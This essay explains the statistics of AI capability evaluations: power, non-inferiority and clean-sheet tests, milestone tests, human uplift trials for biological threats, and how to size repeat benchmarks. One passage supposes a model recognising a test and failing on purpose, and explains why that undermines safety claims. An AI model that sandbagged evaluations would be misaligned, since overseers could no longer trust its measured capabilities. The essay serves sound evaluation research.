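Suppose 10% of novices succeed at a dangerous task using only the internet, and 20% succeed with a model's help. A trial with 50 people in each group would detect a significant increase only about 40% of the time, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. In the other 60% of cases, the developer could truthfully report no significant difference, even though the model doubles the success rate. If the trial were repeated at the same size, both trials would miss the effect about 36% of the time, and the second would look like a successful replication of the first.

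A *non-inferiority test* starts from the assumption that the effect is at least as large as a stated threshold, instead of the usual assumption that there is no effect. The developer can claim a smaller effect only if the data contradict this starting assumption. (The name comes from drug trials, where researchers use the test to show that a new treatment isn't worse than an old one by more than a set margin.) The threshold should be the smallest effect that matters, chosen before anyone sees the results. The claim passes if the upper end of the confidence interval is below the threshold. An *equivalence test* also rules out a large effect in the other direction, but for a dangerous capability only an increase matters.

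With a threshold of 10 percentage points, the trial with 50 people per group would wrongly clear the dangerous model about 5% of the time instead of 60%. But it would clear a model that gives no help only about half the time. Clearing such a model 80% of the time would take about 112 people per group, or about 450 with a threshold of 5 points. Because low power now makes such a model less likely to be cleared, the developer has a reason to run a larger trial.

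### Clean sheets

Many evaluations have no comparison group. The model attempts a dangerous task many times, and the threshold is a success rate. A *clean sheet* is a result with no successes.

If the model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean sheet rules out the rate *p* with 95% confidence if this chance is at most 5%, which requires

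*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

To rule out a success rate of 1% or higher with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs 299 trials without a success. Ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995 such trials, and ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956. Ten failures in ten trials rule out only rates above about 26%. For larger numbers of trials, the rule of three gives a good approximation: after *n* trials without a success, the upper limit on the success rate is about 3/*n*.

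The 299-trial test also fails many models that are well below the 1% threshold. If a model's true success rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, the chance of no successes is 0.999²⁹⁹, or about 74%, so the model fails the test about 26% of the time. An evaluator can increase power by running more trials and allowing one or two successes. Each row of the table gives a test that rules out a success rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence.

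| Successes allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

The evaluator has to choose a row before starting. Suppose someone plans 299 trials and, if they see one success, runs another 174 to qualify for the second row. That procedure would clear a model with a 1% success rate 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

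### Stopping early and testing several capabilities

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact tests of this kind, and their power, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, probably a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They also propose a sequential test, in which the evaluator checks the evidence as it comes in and stops when it is strong enough. When the capability is absent, this test takes up to 40% fewer trials on average.

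A sequential test compares two possible success rates, such as a threshold of 1% and a safe rate of 0.1%. Each failure multiplies the relative evidence for the safe rate by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each success divides it by ten. If the evaluator clears the model only when the relative evidence reaches 20, a model at the threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing, however often the evaluator checks the results. A model that never succeeds would pass after 332 trials, 30% fewer than the 473 in the table, but a single success would raise the requirement to 587.

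Developers usually test for several dangerous capabilities. If a model had ten of them, each at exactly the threshold rate, separate tests at the 5% level would wrongly clear at least one about 40% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give two standard corrections for this. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each of the ten would need 528 trials without a success instead of 299. The Simes correction ranks the p-values and applies a less strict limit to the larger ones.

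A developer that draws separate conclusions about ten capabilities needs a correction if it wants to avoid even one false clearance, but a single claim that all ten are absent doesn't need one, because the model has to pass every test. Passing all ten is very hard when the tests are small. A model with a true rate of 0.1% for each capability would pass all ten 299-trial tests only about 5% of the time.

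Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their methods to published data. They report that several widely cited evaluations used to claim that a capability is absent had too little statistical power at the thresholds implied by the associated policy claims. Their abstract doesn't name the evaluations.

### How much a clean sheet should change a belief

Ruling out a 1% success rate with 95% confidence doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%. That chance also depends on how plausible a high rate was before the test. Kaur separates the evidence from the prior belief by comparing two hypotheses: the harm rate is some elevated value *p*, or it is half of *p*. After *n* trials without harm, the odds in favour of the elevated rate change by a factor of

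[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ.

The table applies this to 520 trials, the size of the AdvBench test suite, for someone who starts out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely. The last two columns show how many trials without harm are needed to halve the odds or cut them to a tenth.

| Elevated rate | Probability of the elevated rate after 520 clean trials | Trials to halve the odds | Trials to cut the odds tenfold |
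|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 44% | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 49% | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 50% | 138,629 | 460,514 |

So the same clean sheet is strong evidence about a fairly common harm and almost no evidence about a rare one. Kaur defines the *evidential ceiling* as the largest shift in the odds that one result could produce within a given budget. If evaluators can run at most 100,000 trials, a clean sheet can't halve the odds once the elevated rate is below about 1 in 72,000. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends looking for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

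Comparing the elevated rate with half that rate suits a claim that a new model is safer. For a claim that a capability is absent, it is more natural to compare the elevated rate with zero. This requires roughly half as many trials and moves the limit to about 1 in 144,000, which is still too high to detect very rare harms.

One harmful answer in 520 trials is stronger evidence than none only if the elevated rate is below about 0.13%. If the elevated rate is 1%, one harmful answer favours the lower rate, because the elevated rate would have produced about five. But a success that other testers can reproduce does show that the model can do the task. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes such a success as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, and warns that nobody can be certain how far they extend beyond it.

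Better testing can achieve more than extra prompts. In Kaur's example, which uses illustrative rates, an expert adapts each attack to the model's replies, and the campaigns succeed against 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign would then reduce the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. With a harm rate of 0.1%, the same reduction would take about 4,400 fixed prompts. If the campaigns also succeeded against 85% of safe models, five failures would be weaker evidence of safety than one failure at the original rates. To measure the success rate against dangerous models, developers need a positive control, a model known to have the capability. Kaur finds that developers often build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them.

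### Tasks made of several steps

A low success rate is less reassuring if someone can try many times. A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. For a long task, the risk also depends on whether a failure erases earlier progress.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tests that divide a task into milestones. The evaluator starts the AI agent from a prepared state before each milestone and records whether it reaches that milestone. Suppose there are *k* milestones, each with a small success probability *p*, and the agent can make *B* attempts in total, each at a single milestone. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, its chance of finishing the task is roughly *Bp*ᵏ. If it keeps all its progress, the chance is roughly (*Bp*)ᵏ / *k*!, which grows much faster with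 the number of attempts.

They apply this to a test that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024, in which two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. Forty failures are consistent, at 97.5% confidence, with a success rate of up to 8.8% at every milestone. If each failure erases all progress, the agent has to pass four milestones in a row, and even at 8.8% its chance of finishing within 185 attempts is below 1%. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and its chance of finishing stays below 1% for only the first 10 attempts.

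The gap widens for larger campaigns. To guarantee that an agent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of finishing within a million attempts, testers would need to see about 1,200 failures if progress is lost, and about 16 million if it is kept. Many tasks save some progress along the way. Over many attempts, an agent will almost certainly get through the shorter stretches between saved points. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, for rare risks, the most efficient test puts nearly all its trials into the stretches that the agent is still unlikely to complete, and divides those trials equally among the milestones there.

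These guarantees assume that the agent never has a better chance at a milestone in real use than it had in the test, whatever has happened so far. The test can't check this. Suppose that in 1% of campaigns an agent finds an approach that works at every step, and in the rest it fails at every step. If two milestones were tested separately from fresh starts, the agent would pass each 1% of the time. That suggests a 0.01% chance of passing both with one attempt at each, but the real chance is 1%. Prepared starting states may also differ from those the agent would reach by itself. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite work by Højmark and colleagues, who found that milestone tests can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

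### Trials with human participants

The closest AI equivalent of a psychology experiment is an *uplift trial*, which compares people who have a model's help with people who don't. Some early trials were very small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAND study that compared 15 teams planning hypothetical biological attacks. The difference between teams with and without a model had a p-value of 0.64. With so few teams, that result was compatible with either a large effect or none.

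OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a larger trial, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each cohort had GPT-4 as well as the internet. GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. Neither increase was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, although according to a footnote the difference would have been significant if total accuracy had been the only outcome. With 25 people in each group, even an uncorrected one-sided test has 80% power only for effects of at least about 0.7 standard deviations. Correcting for 25 comparisons would raise this minimum to just over 1.

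The correction makes false alarms less likely but real effects easier to miss. That is a bad tradeoff in a safety test, and OpenAI acknowledges that missing a real risk may be much worse than a false alarm. OpenAI also planned to use the trial's data to choose the size of later trials. This would be sensible if OpenAI used only the spread of the scores, but using the measured increase would repeat the error of the common power rule and risk false reassurance.

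Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested practical laboratory skill in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet with the leading AI models of mid-2025, over 39 sessions of four hours each. The main outcome was completing a sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed it, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial can't rule out that AI doubled the success rate.

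Hong and colleagues planned the trial for 90% power, assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Both rates were far lower. Given the internet group's success rate of 6.6%, they calculate that the trial had 36% power if AI doubled the odds of success and 73% if it tripled them. For 80% power, AI would have had to raise the success rate to nearly 20%. This calculation adds information because it doesn't use the observed effect, unlike the retrospective power calculations that Card and colleagues warn against.

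Realised power was below intended power, as in the shortfall Vu describes, but the cause was different. The planners relied on experts and a pilot, not on an earlier significant result, and their main mistake was to underestimate how hard the tasks were. Even if AI had nearly tripled the odds of success, as the assumed rates imply, the low success rate without AI would have cut power from 90% to about 70%.

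Other parts of the data suggest a modest benefit. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues chose to pool all the tasks, and they estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 (the upper limit matches the main result's by coincidence). People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. This is much better evidence about small effects than nine completions among 153 people, but a new trial should check it because it was not the planned analysis.

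The benefit was large on computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied 57 novices and found that those using models from about the same period were 4.16 times as accurate as those without AI. The models often did better on their own than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them. A null result in a human trial may therefore partly reflect the users' inexperience.

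| Trial | Participants | Result | 95% interval | Approximate smallest effect detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 100, in four groups of 25 | Accuracy up 0.88 points (experts) and 0.25 (students) | – | 0.7 standard deviations, before correction |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Success rate multiplied by 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | A rise from 6.6% to nearly 20% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Accuracy multiplied by 4.16 | 2.63 to 6.87 | A doubling of accuracy, judging by the interval's width |

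The laboratory and computer studies measured different skills, so their results don't contradict each other. A developer who cited only the laboratory trial could claim that AI made no significant difference, even though Zhang and colleagues found that it greatly improved novices' ability to answer difficult biology questions.

Developers also need a rule for turning such results into decisions. Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, count an increase as "material" if it is statistically significant and large enough to matter. In their trial, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack plans, only the radiological results met this standard. Setting the criteria in advance improves on earlier practice. But under this rule, a trial too small to detect an increase leads to the same verdict as a trial showing no increase. To claim safety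 in the other three domains, developers would need confidence intervals that exclude a material increase.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether the company's new model, Beam, helped novices plan a biological attack more than another company's model, Kimi K3. People using Beam scored lower, but Reflection says the result was not statistically significant. The company used the trial as one input to its assessment of the risk of releasing Beam. The lower scores are mildly reassuring, but a small trial without a significant result can't establish that Beam adds no risk.

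Even a precise null result from a large trial can go out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the conversations that participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had with the models. The mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models do not make, so a trial with newer models could find a larger benefit. More participants in the original trial would only have made the estimate of the older models' benefit more precise.

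### When attempts aren't independent

The figure of 299 trials assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose an evaluator runs ten tasks 30 times each and records 300 failures. If the model either always or never solves a given task, the repeats add no information, and the result rules out only that the model can solve more than about 26% of tasks of this kind, rather than more than 1%. Under a beta-binomial model, which Kaur recommends for grouped trials, even a correlation of 0.1 between attempts at the same task would raise the limit to about 2%. Similarly, a hundred prompts count as one trial if an expert adapts them to the model's replies.

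Trials are even less independent if a model recognises that it is being tested and fails on purpose. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a capable model would do this throughout an evaluation. It would then have at least a 10% chance of failing every trial, however many the evaluator ran. Observing no successes could therefore reduce the odds that the model is capable by a factor of ten at most, and going from 3,000 trials to 3 million would barely change that. A positive control doesn't fully solve the problem, because the control model may be less inclined to hide its abilities than the model under test.

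The AI Security Institute uses the term *inability argument* for the argument that a system is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability. It expects developers to explain why their evaluation was good enough, for example with evidence that they guarded against deliberate underperformance by the model and drew out its full ability. It also advises placing less confidence in such an argument as a model's scores approach the level considered dangerous.

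## How to size a repeat evaluation

A team that wants to check a published gain on new questions will usually write too few if it assumes the published gain is the true one. In Miller's 198-question example, one model is truly 5 points better than the other, but with one answer per question, the first team's statistically significant estimates average 11.9 points. A second team that plans for 90% power to detect an 11.9-point gain will use 332 questions and have 28% power to detect the true 5-point gain. Statisticians have proposed several better rules, and the same example shows how much they differ.

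### Planning for the smallest effect that matters

The team puts the smallest gain that would change a decision into Miller's sample-size formula, so noise in the first estimate can't affect the number of questions. If that gain is 5 points, the repeat evaluation needs about 1,870 questions for 90% power, nearly six times as many as before.

Realised power matches intended power here only because the true gain is also 5 points. A team that cares about gains as small as 3 points needs about 5,190 questions and would almost certainly detect a gain of 5. A team that cares only about gains of 8 points or more needs 730 questions and has a 53% chance of detecting a gain of 5. That lower chance isn't a planning error, because the team decided in advance that it was willing to miss a gain that small.

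The rule's weakness is that the threshold is a judgement, and a team with money for 730 questions can persuade itself that no difference smaller than 8 points matters. Medical researchers are supposed to plan around such a threshold, but van Zwet and Goodman (2022), in *How large should the next study be?*, observe that most assume an overoptimistic difference or cite the one their resources can detect. Using 45,955 results from the Cochrane database of medical reviews, they estimate that the median study has 15% power against the true effect and that only 12% of studies have at least 80% power. A team should therefore write down its threshold, with a reason, before it works out what it can afford.

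### Planning for a fraction of the original estimate

Under the fractional rule, planning for 75% of 11.9 points takes about 590 questions and gives 45% power. Planning for 50% takes about 1,330 questions and gives 78% power.

The right fraction here would be 42%, but the second team can't know that. *Power Calculations for Replication Studies* (Micheloud and Held, 2022) suggests basing the discount on earlier replications in the same field, but AI doesn't yet have a figure for this. Fields also differ a lot, with replication effects averaging 66% of the original size in the economics project and 37% in the psychology project. Those averages would imply about 760 and 2,420 questions respectively.

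### Using 2.5 times the original sample

Simonsohn proposed using a replication to test instead whether the true effect is too small for the original study to have detected. The usual cut-off is an effect that would have given the original study 33% power. If there is no effect, a replication 2.5 times as large as the original has about an 80% chance of showing that the effect is below this cut-off. The calculation doesn't use the original estimate, so it isn't distorted if that estimate is exaggerated.

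In the example, the rule gives 495 questions, and the cut-off is a gain of 7.2 points.

| Result of the repeat | If the true gain is 0 | If the true gain is 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Significant gain | 2.5% | 39% |
| Gain too small for the first team to have detected | 78% | 18% |
| Neither | 20% | 43% |

An ordinary analysis would count the last two rows as failures to replicate. Simonsohn's approach is better because it treats the "neither" results as uninformative.

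However, the cut-off depends on the size of the original study, not on which gains are useful. If the first team had used only 30 questions, with the same noise per question, the rule would require 75 questions in the repeat. Any gain below about 18 points would count as too small for the original study to have detected, although many people would want to know about a gain of 10 points.

### Averaging power over the uncertainty in the estimate

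Instead of assuming that the true gain is exactly 11.9 points, Micheloud and Held recommend calculating *predictive power*, which averages the chance of success over the range of true gains that the original estimate makes plausible. If that estimate is *t* standard errors from zero and the repeat is *c* times as large as the original, then

predictive power = Φ((√*c* × *t* − 1.96) / √(*c* + 1)).

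The common power rule uses the predictive power formula without the division by √(*c* + 1). It gives 90% power with 332 questions, but predictive power at that size is 78%, and raising it to 90% takes about 690 questions.

Realised power with 690 questions is still only 50%. The average allows for error in either direction, but it is centred on 11.9 points, which is too high. Micheloud and Held therefore also suggest shrinking the centre towards zero. Shrinking it by 25% raises the number of questions needed to about 2,530 and realised power to 97%. If the team shrinks it by 50%, no number of questions gives 90% predictive power, because the calculation then allows a more than 10% chance that the model the first team found better is really no better.

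Van Zwet and Goodman based the discount on data rather than a guess. They used the Cochrane results to estimate how large true effects usually are relative to their standard errors, then calculated how much larger than the original a replication has to be. The table compares their multipliers with those from the common power rule.

| Original p-value | Common power rule, 90% target | Van Zwet and Goodman, 80% target | Van Zwet and Goodman, 90% target |
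|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 16.3 | 133.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 13.4 |
| 0.005 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 8.3 |
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.8 |

By one calculation, if a finding has a p-value of 0.05, a replication 2.6 times as large as the original would succeed half the time. That is about the size the common power rule gives for 90% power.

The 90% target requires such a large sample because about 7% of results with a p-value of 0.05 have the wrong sign, and replications of those results will hardly ever succeed. To reach 90% overall, nearly all the other replications have to succeed, including those of tiny true effects.

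A gain of 11.9 points in the example has a p-value of about 0.012. Interpolating between van Zwet and Goodman's figures, the repeat needs roughly 1,130 questions for 80% power and 3,300 for 90%. But their figures are for medicine, where they find that a same-sized replication of a result with a p-value of 0.05 has a 29% chance of success. Vu and Faridani estimate 10% for social science. Someone would have to collect a large set of AI comparisons, with standard errors, to find out how likely benchmark gains are to replicate.

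### Taking the largest feasible sample

Vu and Faridani recommend using the largest sample a team can manage. When the result will inform a specific decision, they would weigh the cost of more data against how bad it would be to adopt something useless or reject something that works.

Using the largest feasible sample avoids guessing the true effect, but it doesn't specify a sample size, and a team can call almost any sample the largest feasible one. The team should at least report the minimum effect its sample could detect. In the example, with 1,000 new questions and one answer to each, that is 5.9 points at 80% power.

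### Adding data in planned stages

A team can also collect part of the data, look at the result, and continue only if necessary. The social science replication project did this, but Micheloud and Held point out that its researchers could stop early only for success and did not report adjusting the significance threshold. Testing at a 5% threshold after each of two equal stages gives a false-positive rate of about 8%.

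If the team checks the results halfway through and again at the end, a standard correction requires the estimate to be 2.18 standard errors from zero at each check, instead of 1.96. To keep 90% power for a gain of 5 points, the maximum rises from 1,870 questions to about 2,060. If the true gain is 5 points, however, the repeat would stop halfway 59% of the time, so it would use only about 1,450 questions on average. If the team also stops whenever the first half shows no gain, it will abandon a model with no true gain about half the time and a model that is truly 5 points better less than 1% of the time.

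A team can repeat the original error when it decides whether to continue. Suppose the first half of the repeat evaluation shows a gain of 2 points. If the team assumes that the true gain is 11.9 points, the chance of eventual success is over 99.9%. Micheloud and Held's formulas give 39% if the team combines the original estimate with the new data and allows for the uncertainty in both, and 21% if it uses only the new data.

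Staging saves less on a benchmark if the team has to write all the questions in advance. It is more useful when each attempt is expensive to run or each answer needs an expert to mark it. Tests for the absence of a dangerous capability can use a similar design.

### The rules compared

The table applies the rules to the example. Unless stated otherwise, the target is 90% and each model answers each question once.

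| Rule | New questions | Power to detect the true gain of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Full original estimate | 332 | 28% |
| 2.5 times the original sample | 495 | 39% |
| 75% of the original estimate | 590 | 45% |
| Predictive power, no shrinkage | 690 | 50% |
| Van Zwet and Goodman's multiplier, 80% target | 1,130 | 71% |
| 50% of the original estimate | 1,330 | 78% |
| Smallest effect that matters, if that is 5 points | 1,870 | 90% |
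| The same, in two stages | 2,060 at most, 1,450 on average | 90% |
| Predictive power, 25% shrinkage | 2,530 | 97% |
| Van Zwet and Goodman's multiplier, 90% target | 3,300 | 99% |

Planning for the smallest effect that matters is the best default for AI evaluations. It is the only one of these rules that bases the sample size on the decision the evaluation will inform, and evaluators can already estimate the variances it needs. The other rules are useful as a check. If a team's threshold is close to a published gain that was barely significant, the team probably chose the threshold to match that gain.

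### Cheap answers and expensive questions

AI evaluators have some advantages over psychologists. They can ask a model the same question many times with no memory carried over, whereas a person can't repeat an experiment as if for the first time. They can give two models identical questions, which in Card and colleagues' example cut the number of questions needed by a factor of more than four. They can also repeat a test under nearly identical conditions, though this takes care. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the computing setup alone can change coding agents' scores by more than the few points separating the top models.

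Collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the number of questions needed for 90% power from 1,870 to about 607, but raises the total number of answers per model from 1,870 to about 6,070. At least about 467 questions are needed, however many answers are collected for each.

The best balance depends on the relative costs. Suppose writing one question costs *r* times as much as collecting one answer to it from each model. In the notation of Miller's formula, the cheapest design collects about

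*K* = √(*r* × (*σ*²_A + *σ*²_B) / *ω*²)

answers per question. In the example, the ratio of answer variance to question variance is 3. If a question costs as much as 100 pairs of answers, the team should collect about 17 answers to each. This cuts the total cost by about two thirds compared with a single answer. If a question costs no more than a pair of answers, about two answers are enough.

Evaluators can't easily write thousands of questions that only an expert could answer, and retraining a frontier model 99 times per method to confirm a 2-point gain is impractical. A team that can't reach the required sample size can report its minimum detectable effect and make a narrower claim. It could also test a training method on smaller models, though the result may not hold for large ones, or have several laboratories write questions and pool their results.

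### What a report should state

Anyone sizing a repeat needs information that only the first team has. A report should therefore state:

- whether the claim is about these questions, this kind of question, or the training method
- the number of questions, any groups they fall into, and the number of answers and training runs
- the standard error of the gain itself, with the question and answer variances given separately
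- the smallest effect that matters, and when the team chose it
- the prompt, model settings, software, computing limits and grader
- how many models, prompts or runs the team tried before choosing the ones it reported.

Publishing the mark for every answer would cover the third item and let others check it. Separate error bars for the two models aren't enough, because combining them ignores the gain in precision from pairing and can make a repeat several times larger than necessary.

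The first item also matters for safety claims. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a particular set of evaluations.

Current reports often omit basic details. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Ghaderi, 2026) scored papers on how fully they described their evaluations. Eight papers on agents averaged 0.38 out of 1, and four on older kinds of benchmark averaged 0.66. None of the agent papers disclosed the cost of running the models, which a team would want to know when planning a repeat. The scores come from one person's single reading. None of the five scoring categories is devoted to statistical uncertainty, so even a perfect score wouldn't guarantee that others could size a repeat.

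Official guidance is at an early stage. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft, AI 800-2. The draft guidance is voluntary and has three parts, on choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. Comments closed on 31 March, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

The draft's third part addresses the same need as the list above, but its scope is narrower. It deals with automated benchmark tests of models, so it isn't designed for repeats that involve retraining or human participants. NIST's separate report on statistical models, AI 800-3, supplies a method for the third item on the list. For human trials, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced another draft in November, with comments open until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands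 for "super intelligence", the term that US agencies now have to use for AI.)

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, has started to produce international guidance. Its *Best Practice* (2026) builds on AI 800-2 and still links to the January draft. *Best Practice* advises evaluators to use power analysis and to choose numbers of questions and trials that balance power against budget. It does not say what gain the power analysis should assume, which is the choice that the common power rule gets wrong. It also excludes the interpretation of results from its scope.

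### Reading the outcome

Suppose the second team uses 332 questions and finds a gain of 5 points. The result isn't significant, so by the usual standard the repeat has failed. But its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.2 to 12.2 points, and the first team's runs from 2.6 to 21.2. The two estimates differ by 6.9 points, with a standard error of 6.0, so they don't conflict.

Agreement of this kind is weak evidence, because a noisy original result is compatible with almost any new one. Comparing the new interval with zero and with the smallest effect that matters is more useful. If the smallest effect that matters is 5 points, the interval includes both values, so the team still doesn't know whether the gain is real or large enough to matter. With 1,870 questions, the same estimate would have an interval from 2.0 to 8.0 points, and the team could conclude that there is a gain, but not that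 it reaches 5 points.

Pooling the data from repeat evaluations is much better than counting how many gave a significant result. If five teams each write their own 332 questions and test the same two models in the same way, the chance that most of them get a significant result is only 13%. Their pooled data would cover 1,660 questions and have 86% power. This works only if each team writes new questions, since running the same 332 five times would reduce only the noise in the models' answers.

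If people repeated an evaluation because the first result was significant, the repeats alone give a fairer estimate than pooling them with the original. For example, pooling the first team's 11.9 points with the 5 points found in a repeat of 332 questions gives an estimate of 7.6 points, which is still too high. Micheloud and Held add that a pooled analysis needs a p-value below 0.00125 to be as demanding as two separately significant studies, and that a very strong original result could meet that threshold with almost no new data.

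The same caution applies to success rates across a field. If 20 teams used the common power rule to repeat significant gains like the one in the example, about six would succeed, even though every gain was real and every team had planned for 90% power. Six successes would suggest a crisis if compared with the 18 expected at 90% power. A fair comparison uses the number expected from realistic estimates of the true gains, as in Vu's predictions for economics and psychology.
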